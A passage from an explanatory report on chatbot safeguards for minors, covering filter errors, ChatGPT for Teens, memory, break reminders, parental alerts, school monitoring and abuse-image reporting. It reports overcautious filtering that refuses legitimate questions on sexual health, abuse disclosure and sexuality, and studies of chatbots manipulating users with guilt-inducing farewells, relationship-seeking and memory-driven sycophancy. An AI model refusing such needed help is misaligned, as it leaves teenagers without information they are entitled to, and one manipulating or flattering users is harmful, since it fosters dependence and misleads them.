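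The errors also matter more if most teenagers who mention sex want information. Suppose they send 9,000 questions about health and relationships and 1,000 requests for erotica. Filters with the 8.7% false-positive rate above and the 5.5% miss rate from the table would stop 945 requests for erotica and about 785 legitimate questions, so nearly half of their refusals would be mistakes.

The clearest measurements come from web filters, an older technology. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson et al., 2002) tested the filters that American schools and libraries used. Changing the filters from their least to their most restrictive settings increased the share of pornography they blocked only from 87% to 91%, but increased the share of health sites they blocked from 1.4% to 24%. Even at the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked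 about 10% of the health sites that the researchers had found with search terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

Modern classifiers account for context far better than those filters did, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots. The same pattern could still appear if a developer lowers the threshold for blocking after every scandal. Gay and transgender teenagers would probably be among the first to notice, because a badly designed classifier may treat their identity itself as a sexual subject. A boy who asks how to tell his friends that he is gay needs the same kind of answer as one who asks how to tell them that he has a girlfriend. Referring every such question to parents could also do harm if they are hostile. OpenAI's models are meant to suggest teachers, counsellors or other trusted people as well.

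Disclosures of abuse are even harder to filter correctly. A 13-year-old who describes what an uncle did to her has to mention sexual acts and a child's age, so her message closely resembles the material a classifier should block. If the software replaces the answer with a notice about prohibited content, she may conclude that she has done something wrong. The system should accept her account and direct her to help without adding sexual detail. This is much easier if the developer sets different rules for what a child may type and what the chatbot may answer.

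OpenAI restricts the form and purpose of an answer more than its subject. A teenager who asks "How does the morning-after pill work?" wants facts, and OpenAI promises users easy access to reliable "safety-critical information" in its Model Spec. A request to act out the sexual encounter of the night before is role-play, so the restriction applies. One of OpenAI's principles for teenagers is to treat them "like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults. Some cases are still difficult, such as a 17-year-old who wants to know what sex feels like, or who is writing a serious short story about a first relationship.

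It is hard to know how well this works in practice, because the published scores for teenagers measure only whether answers break the rules, so a model that refused every question about sex would get a perfect score. OpenAI also tests for unnecessary refusals, and it found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. That result covers sensitive subjects in general and doesn't include separate rates for teen mode or for questions about contraception, abuse or sexual orientation.

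## Which design choices protect a minor beyond content filtering?

Filters check one answer, or at most one conversation, at a time, so they can miss harms that may build up over weeks from answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot every night about being left out at lunch. It answers kindly, asks how the next day went and says it is glad she came back. No filter would block any of this, but after six weeks she may have stopped calling her one friend because the chatbot is easier to talk to. A growing number of lawsuits accuse chatbots of creating such "emotional dependency loops", according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

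To reduce this risk, a developer can change how the chatbot describes itself, what it remembers, when it contacts the user and how long it stays available. Companies have introduced many such features for teenagers, but most of the experiments they are based on were done with adults or on social media.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched the fullest set of these features, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. OpenAI automatically enrols users who give an age of 13 to 17 or who it predicts are under 18, so parents don't have to turn anything on. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

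In study mode, ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions instead of giving the answer. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT suggests switching to this mode. A teenager or parent can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in study mode, and Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that ChatGPT suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

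OpenAI excluded users it knew or predicted to be under 18 from its first test of advertising in ChatGPT, announced in January 2026. This removes one reason to keep teenagers talking, since longer conversations leave more room for advertisements. OpenAI still benefits if teenagers form a habit and later pay for a subscription.

Some controls require a parent to link their account to the teenager's, which is optional. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a linked parent can manage voice mode, image generation and saved memories. The parent also receives alerts about certain dangers but cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's help page, the link may end if ChatGPT later identifies the account holder as an adult. A wrong age prediction could therefore remove the parental controls along with the teen settings.

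Experience from social media suggests few families will link accounts. In January 2024 the chief executive of Snap, which makes Snapchat, told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If ChatGPT's share is similar, the settings OpenAI turns on for everyone matter far more than those it offers to parents.

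### Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot

Google gives minors extra filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. These filters apply only to minors who are signed in. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* also lists bans on simulated romantic relationships and "flirtatious innuendos".

Parents have less control over time on Gemini than on ChatGPT. For supervised accounts, they can only turn Gemini on or off. In November 2026, *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits* (Oberoi, 2026) described messages in the Google app's code that would tell a child their daily time was up, but Google had not released the feature. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that Google also appears to be working on alerts for parents when children discuss self-harm.

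Meta tells parents more about ordinary conversations than OpenAI does. In October 2026, it began offering parental supervision in its Meta AI app worldwide (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026). Parents can see the topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026), but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). A list of topics might help a parent start a conversation. It might also reveal that a boy has been asking about being gay, depending on how finely Meta divides the topics.

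Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told CNN in October 2025 that the company would not offer romantic or erotic conversations in Copilot, even to adults. Because the rule applies to everyone, it also covers minors mistaken for adults, as does Google's ban on erotica in Gemini.

### Feelings, romance and dependence

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should not suggest to a minor that it has "personal feelings" for them, imply that it has a body, or claim to be conscious. It also should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in remarks quoted by Constantin that it shouldn't call itself a friend either. If a 13-year-old asks "Do you miss me when I'm at school?", ChatGPT should explain that it is an AI and doesn't miss people, but it can still ask how school was.

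A child who thinks a chatbot misses them may feel guilty about closing the app, or choose it over friends who seem less devoted. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a 2025 essay by Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argues that giving a chatbot a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". Jang wanted ChatGPT to be warm without trying to form an emotional bond with users.

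Children tend to believe a machine that expresses feelings. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. An experimenter then put the robot in a closet while it objected that it was scared. Most of the children said afterwards that the robot had feelings, though the 15-year-olds were less inclined to treat it as a being with moral claims. Every child saw the robot plead, so the experiment cannot show how much the pleading influenced their beliefs. A text chatbot may also be less convincing because it has no face or body.

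In *"I am here for you"* (2025), Pilyoung Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply to a young person with an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot wrote like a close friend. In the other, it made clear that it was not human and kept to information. The children more often preferred the friendlier version and felt closer to it, but rated the two about equally helpful. Children who preferred the friendlier version tended to have worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety. The children only read the replies, so the experiment measured how much this language appealed to them, not how it would affect them over weeks.

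The best evidence on longer use comes from adults. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 3,500 adults to AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. There was no discernible benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. This supports OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence. However, attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking models, so a developer should test a compromise such as Jang's rather than assume it is safe.

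A chatbot's reply to "goodbye" can also build dependence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults in which a chatbot answered a farewell with, for example, a guilt-inducing remark or a hint that it had more to share. Such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Developers can easily forbid these replies without depriving teenagers of anything useful.

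Despite OpenAI's rules, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person.

### Memory

A chatbot with memory can bring up a child's dog, exam or quarrel weeks later. This can make it seem to know and care about the child, who may be reluctant to give up a chatbot that already has their history. Memory also gives the company a longer record of the child's private life.

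Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* states that users under 18 cannot save facts about themselves for Gemini to use. Google also withholds its broader personalisation, which draws on past chats, from minors. On ChatGPT, a linked parent can manage a teenager's saved memories, but a teenager without a linked parent presumably manages them alone.

Memory may also make a chatbot more likely to agree with its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, making Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to wrongly side with the user. If a lonely 15-year-old believes that all her classmates hate her, a chatbot that agrees could make matters worse. But the study was small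 and measured the models' answers, not whether those answers harmed anyone. No published experiment appears to have compared minors who use a chatbot with and without memory.

Turning memory off also has drawbacks. A student with dyslexia has to explain every day how they like to read instructions. A chatbot with no record of a girl's eating disorder may help her plan a 900-calorie day. Developers can avoid part of this problem by separating the memory a chatbot uses in conversation from the history that safety software checks for warning signs. The software can then detect that a child has been getting worse without the chatbot bringing up last month's quarrel.

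### Notifications, breaks and time limits

A chatbot has more influence on a child's day if it sends unprompted messages, such as "How did the test go?" at nine in the evening, than if it responds only when the child opens it. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training custom chatbots to message users first to bring them back. The simplest protection against this is to prevent chatbots from messaging minors first.

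Evidence on notifications comes from adults and from phones in general. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people in India to spend two weeks receiving their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received three batches a day felt less stressed and more productive than those who received them as usual. People who received none were more anxious and afraid of missing out, and saw few of the benefits. That finding is a weak argument for chatbot notifications, though, because the messages people feared missing came largely from other people.

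Break reminders are meant to interrupt a long session so the user can decide whether to continue. ChatGPT's reminders also tell teenagers that they don't have to reply straight away, according to Constantin. The closest evidence from minors comes from TikTok, which gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. Internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which NPR reported on in 2024, showed that the limit reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes. A video feed differs from a chatbot, but a prompt that a teenager can dismiss in seconds may have as little effect on a chatbot.

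ChatGPT's 90-minute threshold for reminders also misses many patterns of use. In Ofcom's tracking study, even the heaviest quarter of ChatGPT's young visitors averaged about eight minutes a day, so most of them would rarely see a reminder. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT for twenty minutes every night would not see one, although that habit may be more worrying than one long afternoon spent on a history project.

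Firm limits probably work better. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Those who could set binding limits on their own phone use spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on social media and similar apps. They chose their limits, however, whereas a teenager may resent a parent's limit and look for a way round it.

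Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), which describes its settlement with nearly every US state, promises daily limits that teenagers cannot turn off, blocks at night and muted notifications during school hours. Meta points out that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", and teenagers would probably do the same with chatbots. A limit on total time also treats an hour of algebra help the same as an hour of confiding in the chatbot. Night blocks partly avoid this second problem, because few teenagers need help with algebra in the middle of the night and all of them need sleep.

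Whether heavy use causes harm is uncertain. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

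### Reminders that the user is talking to AI

ChatGPT for Teens and other services remind users that they are talking to software. The reminders are most useful when a child is confused about this, which is more likely at 9 than at 16. Google advises parents to explain that Gemini is not a friend or someone to tell secrets to, and warns that its answers can seem "overly encouraging or supportive".

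Most teenagers who grow attached to a chatbot probably know that it is software, so reminding them may achieve little. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that a reminder could even deepen the distress of someone who already feels that only a machine will listen. Their article is an opinion piece about users in general, not an experiment, but it gives developers a reason to avoid showing reminders on a fixed schedule. A reminder between two homework questions does no harm, but one that appears just after a 15-year-old has described wanting to die might feel like a rejection. At that moment, the chatbot should help the teenager reach a person.

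### Giving everyone the minor's settings first

All these protections, except universal rules like Copilot's, depend on recognising that a user is a minor. A developer can reduce that dependence with a *safe default*, which gives everyone the minor's settings until they show that they are adults. OpenAI says it already does this for users whose age it is unsure of. Under a full safe default, an account with an adult birth date would also start in teen mode, even if nothing about it raised doubts about the user's age.

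We can estimate the effect using the earlier figures of 100 million minors and 800 million adults. Suppose that age prediction misses 12% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults. Suppose also that, under either policy, 60% of the restricted adults verify their age, 10% of the restricted minors try to pass as adults, and 5% of the minors who try succeed. All of these rates except the 12% are assumptions.

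| Policy | Minors with adult settings | Adults still in teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction, with appeals | 12.4 million | 16 million |
| Safe default, with age checks | 500,000 | 320 million |

The safe default would protect nearly 12 million more minors but leave about 304 million more adults in teen mode, or roughly 25 adults for each minor. The gain for minors would probably be smaller in practice, because those who now get adult settings without trying would have a new reason to fool the age check. If half of all minors tried, 2.5 million would succeed.

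Adults left in teen mode lose more from some settings than from others. Hardly any adult would lose something they need if a chatbot stopped making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, but a teenager's Quiet Hours could keep a nurse who works nights from using ChatGPT when she wants to.

Developers therefore don't need the same default for every feature. They could bar chatbots from using manipulative farewells or claiming to have feelings with any user, turn on break reminders for everyone but let adults switch them off, and reserve age checks for explicit content. A minor whom the age check missed would then keep most of the protections against dependence. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, makes a harsher version of this argument, calling the teen version an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. This criticism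 goes too far for features such as violent fiction, which adults may reasonably want, but it is fair for features that mainly serve to prolong use.

### Warmth and isolated teenagers

Some isolated teenagers may benefit from a chatbot that is warm and remembers them. A 15-year-old whose parents are hostile to his being gay may have nobody else to talk to at midnight, and a chatbot that keeps reminding him of its limits could feel like another rejection. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty (3%) said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. All the respondents were adults who had chosen the app, and there was no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how many would have recovered without it or how many other users it harmed. Even so, developers should not dismiss these accounts.

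OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) makes a broader case for access, reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This shows that teenagers would lose a great deal if they were shut out, but it provides little evidence about loneliness, because a teenager who uses a chatbot for schoolwork may also confide in it.

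Developmental psychologists say that teenagers need practice with real relationships, including the awkward parts that chatbots leave out. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, said in a statement published by OpenAI that young people might benefit from AI if they balance it with human interactions, which are critical for their social and even biological development. He also called for more protection for younger users. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* is stricter and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship or emotional support.

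The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the psychologists' concern, since the children most drawn to the friend-like chatbot were those with the weakest relationships. A kind reply may help these children more than others, but it may also harm them more if it replaces the effort of finding a friend. Only an experiment that followed such teenagers for months could show which effect is larger. Until then, it seems sensible for chatbots to stay kind but not claim to love or need the user. A chatbot can tell the 15-year-old that being gay is nothing to be ashamed of, and help him work out which teacher or cousin he could tell, without pretending to miss him.

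## When should a minor's conversation alert a parent, a human reviewer or the authorities?

Some conversations require another person to step in, however well the chatbot responds. If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she has written her goodbye letters, a kind reply and a helpline number still leave her alone. OpenAI and Meta therefore scan teenagers' conversations for signs of danger and sometimes alert a parent. They have to decide how certain they must be before alerting a parent, who is not always the safest person to tell.

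### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

OpenAI launched alerts for parents in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software first looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a "small team of specially trained people" reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company expects some false alarms and considers them better than staying silent.

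In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's linked account for violent activity, though it does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. In August it added alerts about possible eating disorders.

Parents learn very little from an alert. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but never includes the conversation. OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript either. A mother may learn that reviewers are seriously worried about self-harm, but to find out what happened she has to ask her daughter or read the chat history on her daughter's phone, which OpenAI can't prevent.

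Alerts work only while the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. Both must accept the link, and either can end it. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents are separated, the other one receives no alerts. OpenAI also warns that alerts may take a few hours to become active after linking and that they are not real-time monitoring.

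### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta introduced similar alerts for its own chatbot in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the alerts were first available to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Vikhyat reports in *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* that a person reviews every alert before Meta sends it.

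Supervising parents can also see which topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI, whereas OpenAI tells parents nothing about conversations until it sends an alert. However, Meta's software may have less evidence for deciding when to alert a parent. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* states that the chatbot will not discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and will point them to help. A teenager who gets that answer may close the app after one message, while ChatGPT might continue the conversation for an hour, which would provide much more evidence.

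Google's alerts for Gemini still appear to be in development, and Anthropic, which bars minors from Claude, has no parents to alert.

### How few families link their accounts

OpenAI has not disclosed how many teenagers have an account linked to a parent's. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed this as an open question at the launch, along with how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one.

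The share of teenagers whose chatbot accounts are linked to a parent's is probably small. On Snapchat, only about 2% of American teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of Instagram's teenagers had turned on parental supervision, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Social Media Today. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it gives no total, so the share may still be small.

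The families who link accounts are probably not the ones who most need alerts, because a parent who sets up the controls and a teenager who accepts them are likely to talk to each other already.

### Why many alerts would be false

Even an accurate system would send many false alerts, because few teenagers are in crisis in any given week. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 million teenagers have linked accounts and 1 in 1,000 of them is in crisis this week. Suppose the software detects 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

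Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot and 10,000 of them are in crisis. Software that flags 90% of the teenagers in crisis and 0.1% of the others would flag 9,000 who are in crisis, miss 1,000, and flag about 10,000 who are not in crisis. If every flag led to an alert, more than half of the alerts would be false, even though the software classifies about 99.9% of teenagers correctly.

The assumption of 1 in 1,000 is plausible. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). That figure covers users of all ages, and the rate among teenagers may differ. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

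| In crisis this week | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 13,500 | 10,000 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate has such a large effect because it applies to almost everyone. Over a year, a rate of 0.1% a week would produce at least one false alarm for about 5% of teenagers who are never in crisis, if each week's errors were independent. A parent who has already received a frightening false alarm over a song lyric may take the next alert less seriously.

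The 10 million is also generous, since it would be a tenth of the 100 million minors who reportedly use ChatGPT. If 1 in 1,000 of those 100 million were in crisis, the 9,000 true alerts would reach the parents of only 9% of the 100,000 minors in crisis. Getting more families to link their accounts would therefore help far more than raising the detection rate from 90% to 95%.

### What human review changes

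A reviewer can read the conversation around a flagged sentence and see, for example, that "I'm going to kill myself" referred to a chemistry test. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms in the first row of the table, but also wrongly dismiss 10% of the true ones. Parents would then receive 8,100 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 89% of alerts would be true. However, the system would miss 1,900 teenagers in crisis instead of 1,000.

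If each of the 19,000 flagged cases took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 80 full-time reviewers, who would also have to cover nights and many languages. OpenAI describes its team as small. It may have fewer teenagers with linked accounts than this example assumes, or its software may pass on only the most serious cases. A company with too few reviewers can raise the threshold for flagging or let cases wait, but either choice could leave a teenager without urgent help.

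Review also reduces privacy. Every week in this example, strangers would read the private conversations of about 10,000 teenagers who were in no danger. Most of their parents would never find out, and the teenagers might not either.

### The cost of waiting for a pattern

A developer can avoid most false alarms by sending an alert only when the software flags a teenager in two consecutive weeks. If the errors are independent and every crisis lasts two weeks, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 10 (0.1% × 0.1% of 9.99 million), while 8,100 of the 10,000 teenagers in crisis still trigger an alert (90% × 90%). But errors can repeat, since a girl who writes horror stories may trigger the software every week. Crises can also be shorter. A boy whose girlfriend left him on Friday may be in danger only that weekend, and an alert that required a second week would reach his parents too late.

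The clearer a sign of danger is, the less repetition a system should require before alerting someone. Instagram alerts supervising parents only when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms associated with suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026). This is sensible for searches, since a single one might be for a school essay. But if a teenager tells a chatbot when she intends to die, the system shouldn't wait for her to repeat it. A developer can use both rules, sending explicit plans to a reviewer immediately and vaguer remarks only if they accumulate over days.

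OpenAI has not disclosed how much its system relies on past conversations. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on test accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, but OpenAI says the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work.

### When to call the police

In 2025 OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that the police might also receive notifications. OpenAI's current help page describes alerts only to parents, and advises them to call emergency services if their child is in immediate danger.

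Police can reach a child at night, when a sleeping parent wouldn't see an emailed alert until morning. In Neosho, Missouri, an officer woke Angel Cholka before dawn to check on her 16-year-old daughter because software had flagged what the girl typed on a school laptop. Cholka hadn't known that the school used such software, according to The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens*.

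But a false alarm does more damage when it sends police to someone's home. If a company called the police in every case that passed review in the example above, officers would make about 1,000 needless visits a week. Some could go badly, particularly for families who have reason to fear the police. It is therefore reasonable to set a much higher threshold for calling them, and a crisis counsellor could be a step in between.

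### Sexual images of children

Companies have less discretion over sexual images of children. US law requires them to report these images when they find them, but does not require them to search for them. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes them available to the appropriate police force. This duty applies whatever the user's age and whether or not a parent has linked an account.

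To find known abuse images, a company converts each uploaded picture into a short string of numbers called a *hash* and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images, so nobody has to look at the picture again. Hashes designed for this purpose barely change if someone shrinks or compresses the picture. A classifier for new images has to determine whether a picture shows a child and whether it is sexual, and may confuse abuse with a toddler in the bath, or a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old. A person therefore usually needs to check the images it flags.

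Some of the people who upload such images are the children in them. A 15-year-old might send a chatbot her own nude photograph to ask what to do about a stranger who is blackmailing her with it. A system that only bans her account treats her like an offender when she needs help. ChatGPT for Teens warns users before some uploads not to share private or sensitive images. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people anonymously ask participating platforms to remove explicit images.

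The number of reports that involve generative AI has grown enormously, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 total has little to do with chatbot users:

| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected material in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
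| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell how the offender used it | more than 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to generate abuse images | more than 30,000 |
| Material that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chats | more than 3,000 |

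Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its AI training data gave the police nothing to act on, because the company did not say where it had found the material. Amazon told Engadget that it scans training data with deliberate caution and knows of no case in which its models generated such images (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

These counts don't measure how common abuse is, because they also depend on how much of it each company detects. A company that receives 1,000 illegal uploads and detects 90% of them would file 900 reports, while one that receives 10,000 and detects 5% would file only 500. According to MediaPost, OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as it did a year earlier. More abuse could explain part of that increase, but so could more users, new features or better detection.

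Companies also mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. They undercount AI-generated material too. From 2023 to 2025, they labelled just over 11,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

### What schools have learned from watching students

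The best evidence on monitoring teenagers' writing comes from American schools. Almost half of American schoolchildren have school devices that track whether they are at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation described in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). Cai (2026) reports in *Beyond the Classroom* that one monitoring provider, Gaggle, scans the emails, documents, chats and images of more than 5.8 million students.

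Such software sometimes finds a child who needs help. The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) describes a student near Seguin, Texas, who was writing about suicide in an online document when Gaggle's employees saw the text and told the school. The superintendent said the district could not have stepped in without the software.

It also flags many other students. Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in one district, about 10% of its enrolment, in the year to October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The share may be higher there because arts students write more fiction, as they seem unlikely to be that much more dangerous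 than others. Some staff welcome even the false alarms, and one counsellor said they let her meet students she might not otherwise have met.

No one knows whether this monitoring prevents suicides. Providers say they have saved thousands of lives, but their evidence is their own internal data, according to EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025). EFF, an American digital rights group that opposes the software, says no comprehensive or independent study has linked the software to greater student safety. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, called the monitoring unproven and argued that identifying a child at risk achieves nothing unless the school can then offer support.

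Figures on false alarms from school monitoring software don't apply well to chatbots. Gaggle looks for violence and bullying as well as self-harm, and it scans essays and emails that students never meant as confessions. A chatbot has the context of a whole conversation, and OpenAI limits its alerts to serious concerns. A teenager can also unlink a ChatGPT account from a parent's, while a student usually can't refuse a school's software. Evidence about outcomes is lacking for both schools and chatbots, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has published data on whether teenagers whose conversations triggered alerts fared better than similar teenagers without alerts.

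### Unsafe homes and teenagers who stop talking

Parental alerts are designed on the assumption that the parent will help. Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father beats her, and the father is her linked parent. OpenAI's alert would not repeat what she said about him, but it would reveal that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. He might take away her phone, her only private way to ask for help.

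Alerts can also expose a teenager's sexuality. Schools have flagged students for sending files that contained the word "gay", according to Education Week (2021). OpenAI's alerts are much narrower, but even if an alert leaves out the transcript, parents may ask why their child was upset. A boy in despair about being gay may then have to explain it to the parents he was hiding it from.

Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but supports Meta's alerts, arguing that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Few people would dispute this when a child is in immediate danger and has loving parents, but it is harder to defend a system that can't identify which parents are loving.

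Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop talking about their worst thoughts. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against surveillance, says that school monitoring similarly makes students hold back in what they search for. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect among minors who use chatbots.

A company could easily overlook teenagers who hide a crisis from its chatbot because they fear an alert, since its detection rate includes only those who speak. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers in crisis stay silent for this reason. If the software detects 90% of the others, its measured detection rate is still 90%, but it finds 7,200 teenagers instead of the 9,000 it would have found if all of them had spoken. The 2,000 who stay silent also miss any helpline number the chatbot would have given them. Some may open a second account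 or use another chatbot that has no alerts.

OpenAI may also use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models. Its help page now lists the setting that allows this as on by default, while an August 2026 version of the page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may reasonably want to know about this setting as well as the alerts.

### Other ways to bring in an adult

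One compromise is to tell the teenager first. ChatGPT could say that a reviewer is about to contact her mother, and ask whether this would put her in danger. She could then explain that her mother is the source of the danger, or decide to tell her mother herself. The warning also gives a teenager time to unlink the account or act sooner, so it is a poor idea when the danger is immediate. It is much less risky to explain in plain words, when the accounts are linked, what leads to an alert, what parents will see and what stays private.

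If a conversation describes abuse by the linked parent, reviewers could contact a child protection service instead of alerting that parent. They would have to judge from a chat whether the accusation is true, but a mistaken call to a trained social worker is easier to correct than an alert to an abuser. OpenAI's help page mentions no such exception.

Another option is to let teenagers choose a trusted adult who is not a parent. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets users aged 18 or older (19 in Korea) name one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. If teenagers had the same choice, a 16-year-old who would never link his account to his father's might name an aunt, and OpenAI would then have someone to notify.

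If minors can choose which adult is alerted, a lonely 13-year-old might name the one who is grooming her. A company could require a parent to approve the contact, but this would exclude teenagers with hostile parents. It could instead accept only people whose role it can check, such as school counsellors, though most of them would not see an alert sent at eleven on a Saturday night. An overnight crisis line could cover those hours if the company paid for enough staff to answer.

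## What have outside tests found when testers pose as minors?

Companies publish little about how well their safeguards work, so much of the public evidence comes from outsiders who open accounts, pose as children and record the answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed test of ChatGPT's teen mode in October 2026. The test covers most of the safeguards described so far, and OpenAI disputes several of its findings.

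### How the institute tested ChatGPT

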